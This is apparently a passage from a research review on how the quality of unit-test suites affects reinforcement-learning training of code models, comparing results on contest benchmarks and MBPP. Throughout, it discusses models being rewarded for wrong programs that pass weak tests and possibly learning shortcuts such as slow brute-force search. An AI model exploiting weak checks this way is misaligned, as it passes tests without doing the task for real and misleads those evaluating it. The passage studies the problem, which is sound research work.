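Stronger suites raised single-attempt scores by roughly one to three points on contest problems, but by almost nothing on MBPP. Chance could account for part of these gains. Even with five seeds per suite, Zhang's estimate had a margin of error of 0.6 to 0.8 points. A single pair of runs would have about twice that margin, and no repeated runs were reported for the contest experiments. Results may vary more or less with larger models and on other benchmarks, so it's unclear how much of RobustTests' 2.4-point lead over CodeContests+ is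 due to chance.

Fewer false negatives probably explain another part of the improvement. The original CodeContests and TACO suites reject many correct programs, so replacing them reduces both false negatives and false positives. On MBPP, by contrast, the stricter suite rejected more acceptable programs than the original. Only the RobustTests experiment tests the effect of false negatives directly, and removing its validator lowered performance by 1.8 points. Neither He and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues separated the two effects, which they could have done by keeping the new checkers and valid inputs but leaving out the hardest tests.

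The suites also differed in how many wrong programs they accepted. About 7% of MBPP's rewards went to confirmed wrong programs, while 39% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong, averaged over difficulty levels. A suite that accepts more wrong programs leaves more room for improvement. Zhang's comparison of leaky and clean tasks partly tests this idea, and the direction of the effect differed between models.

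The length of training is a less convincing explanation. When Zhang doubled the number of steps, the disputed share did not grow. If the batch size of 32 that He and colleagues report refers to problems, their first 100 steps covered at most 3,200 of the roughly 5,000 problems. Most problems would have come up once or not at all, so the model would have had little chance to exploit the same gap repeatedly. Any harm from TACO's tests would then have to come mainly from habits that carry over between problems. However, He and colleagues' runs used many more programs, up to about 102,000 compared with 6,400 in each of Zhang's.

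A model trained on thousands of contest problems with only small test inputs could learn to rely on brute-force search, because slow programs pass those tests. It would then run out of time on new contest problems. Slow programs rarely fail on MBPP's short exercises, so its weak tests may not encourage a habit that hurts elsewhere. No experiment has yet tested this by training one model with large test inputs and another without them, while keeping the rest of the suite the same.

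The effect of model size is also untested. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while the contest experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion. A larger model might find and repeat shortcuts that a small one misses, or it might write so many correct programs that weak tests matter less.
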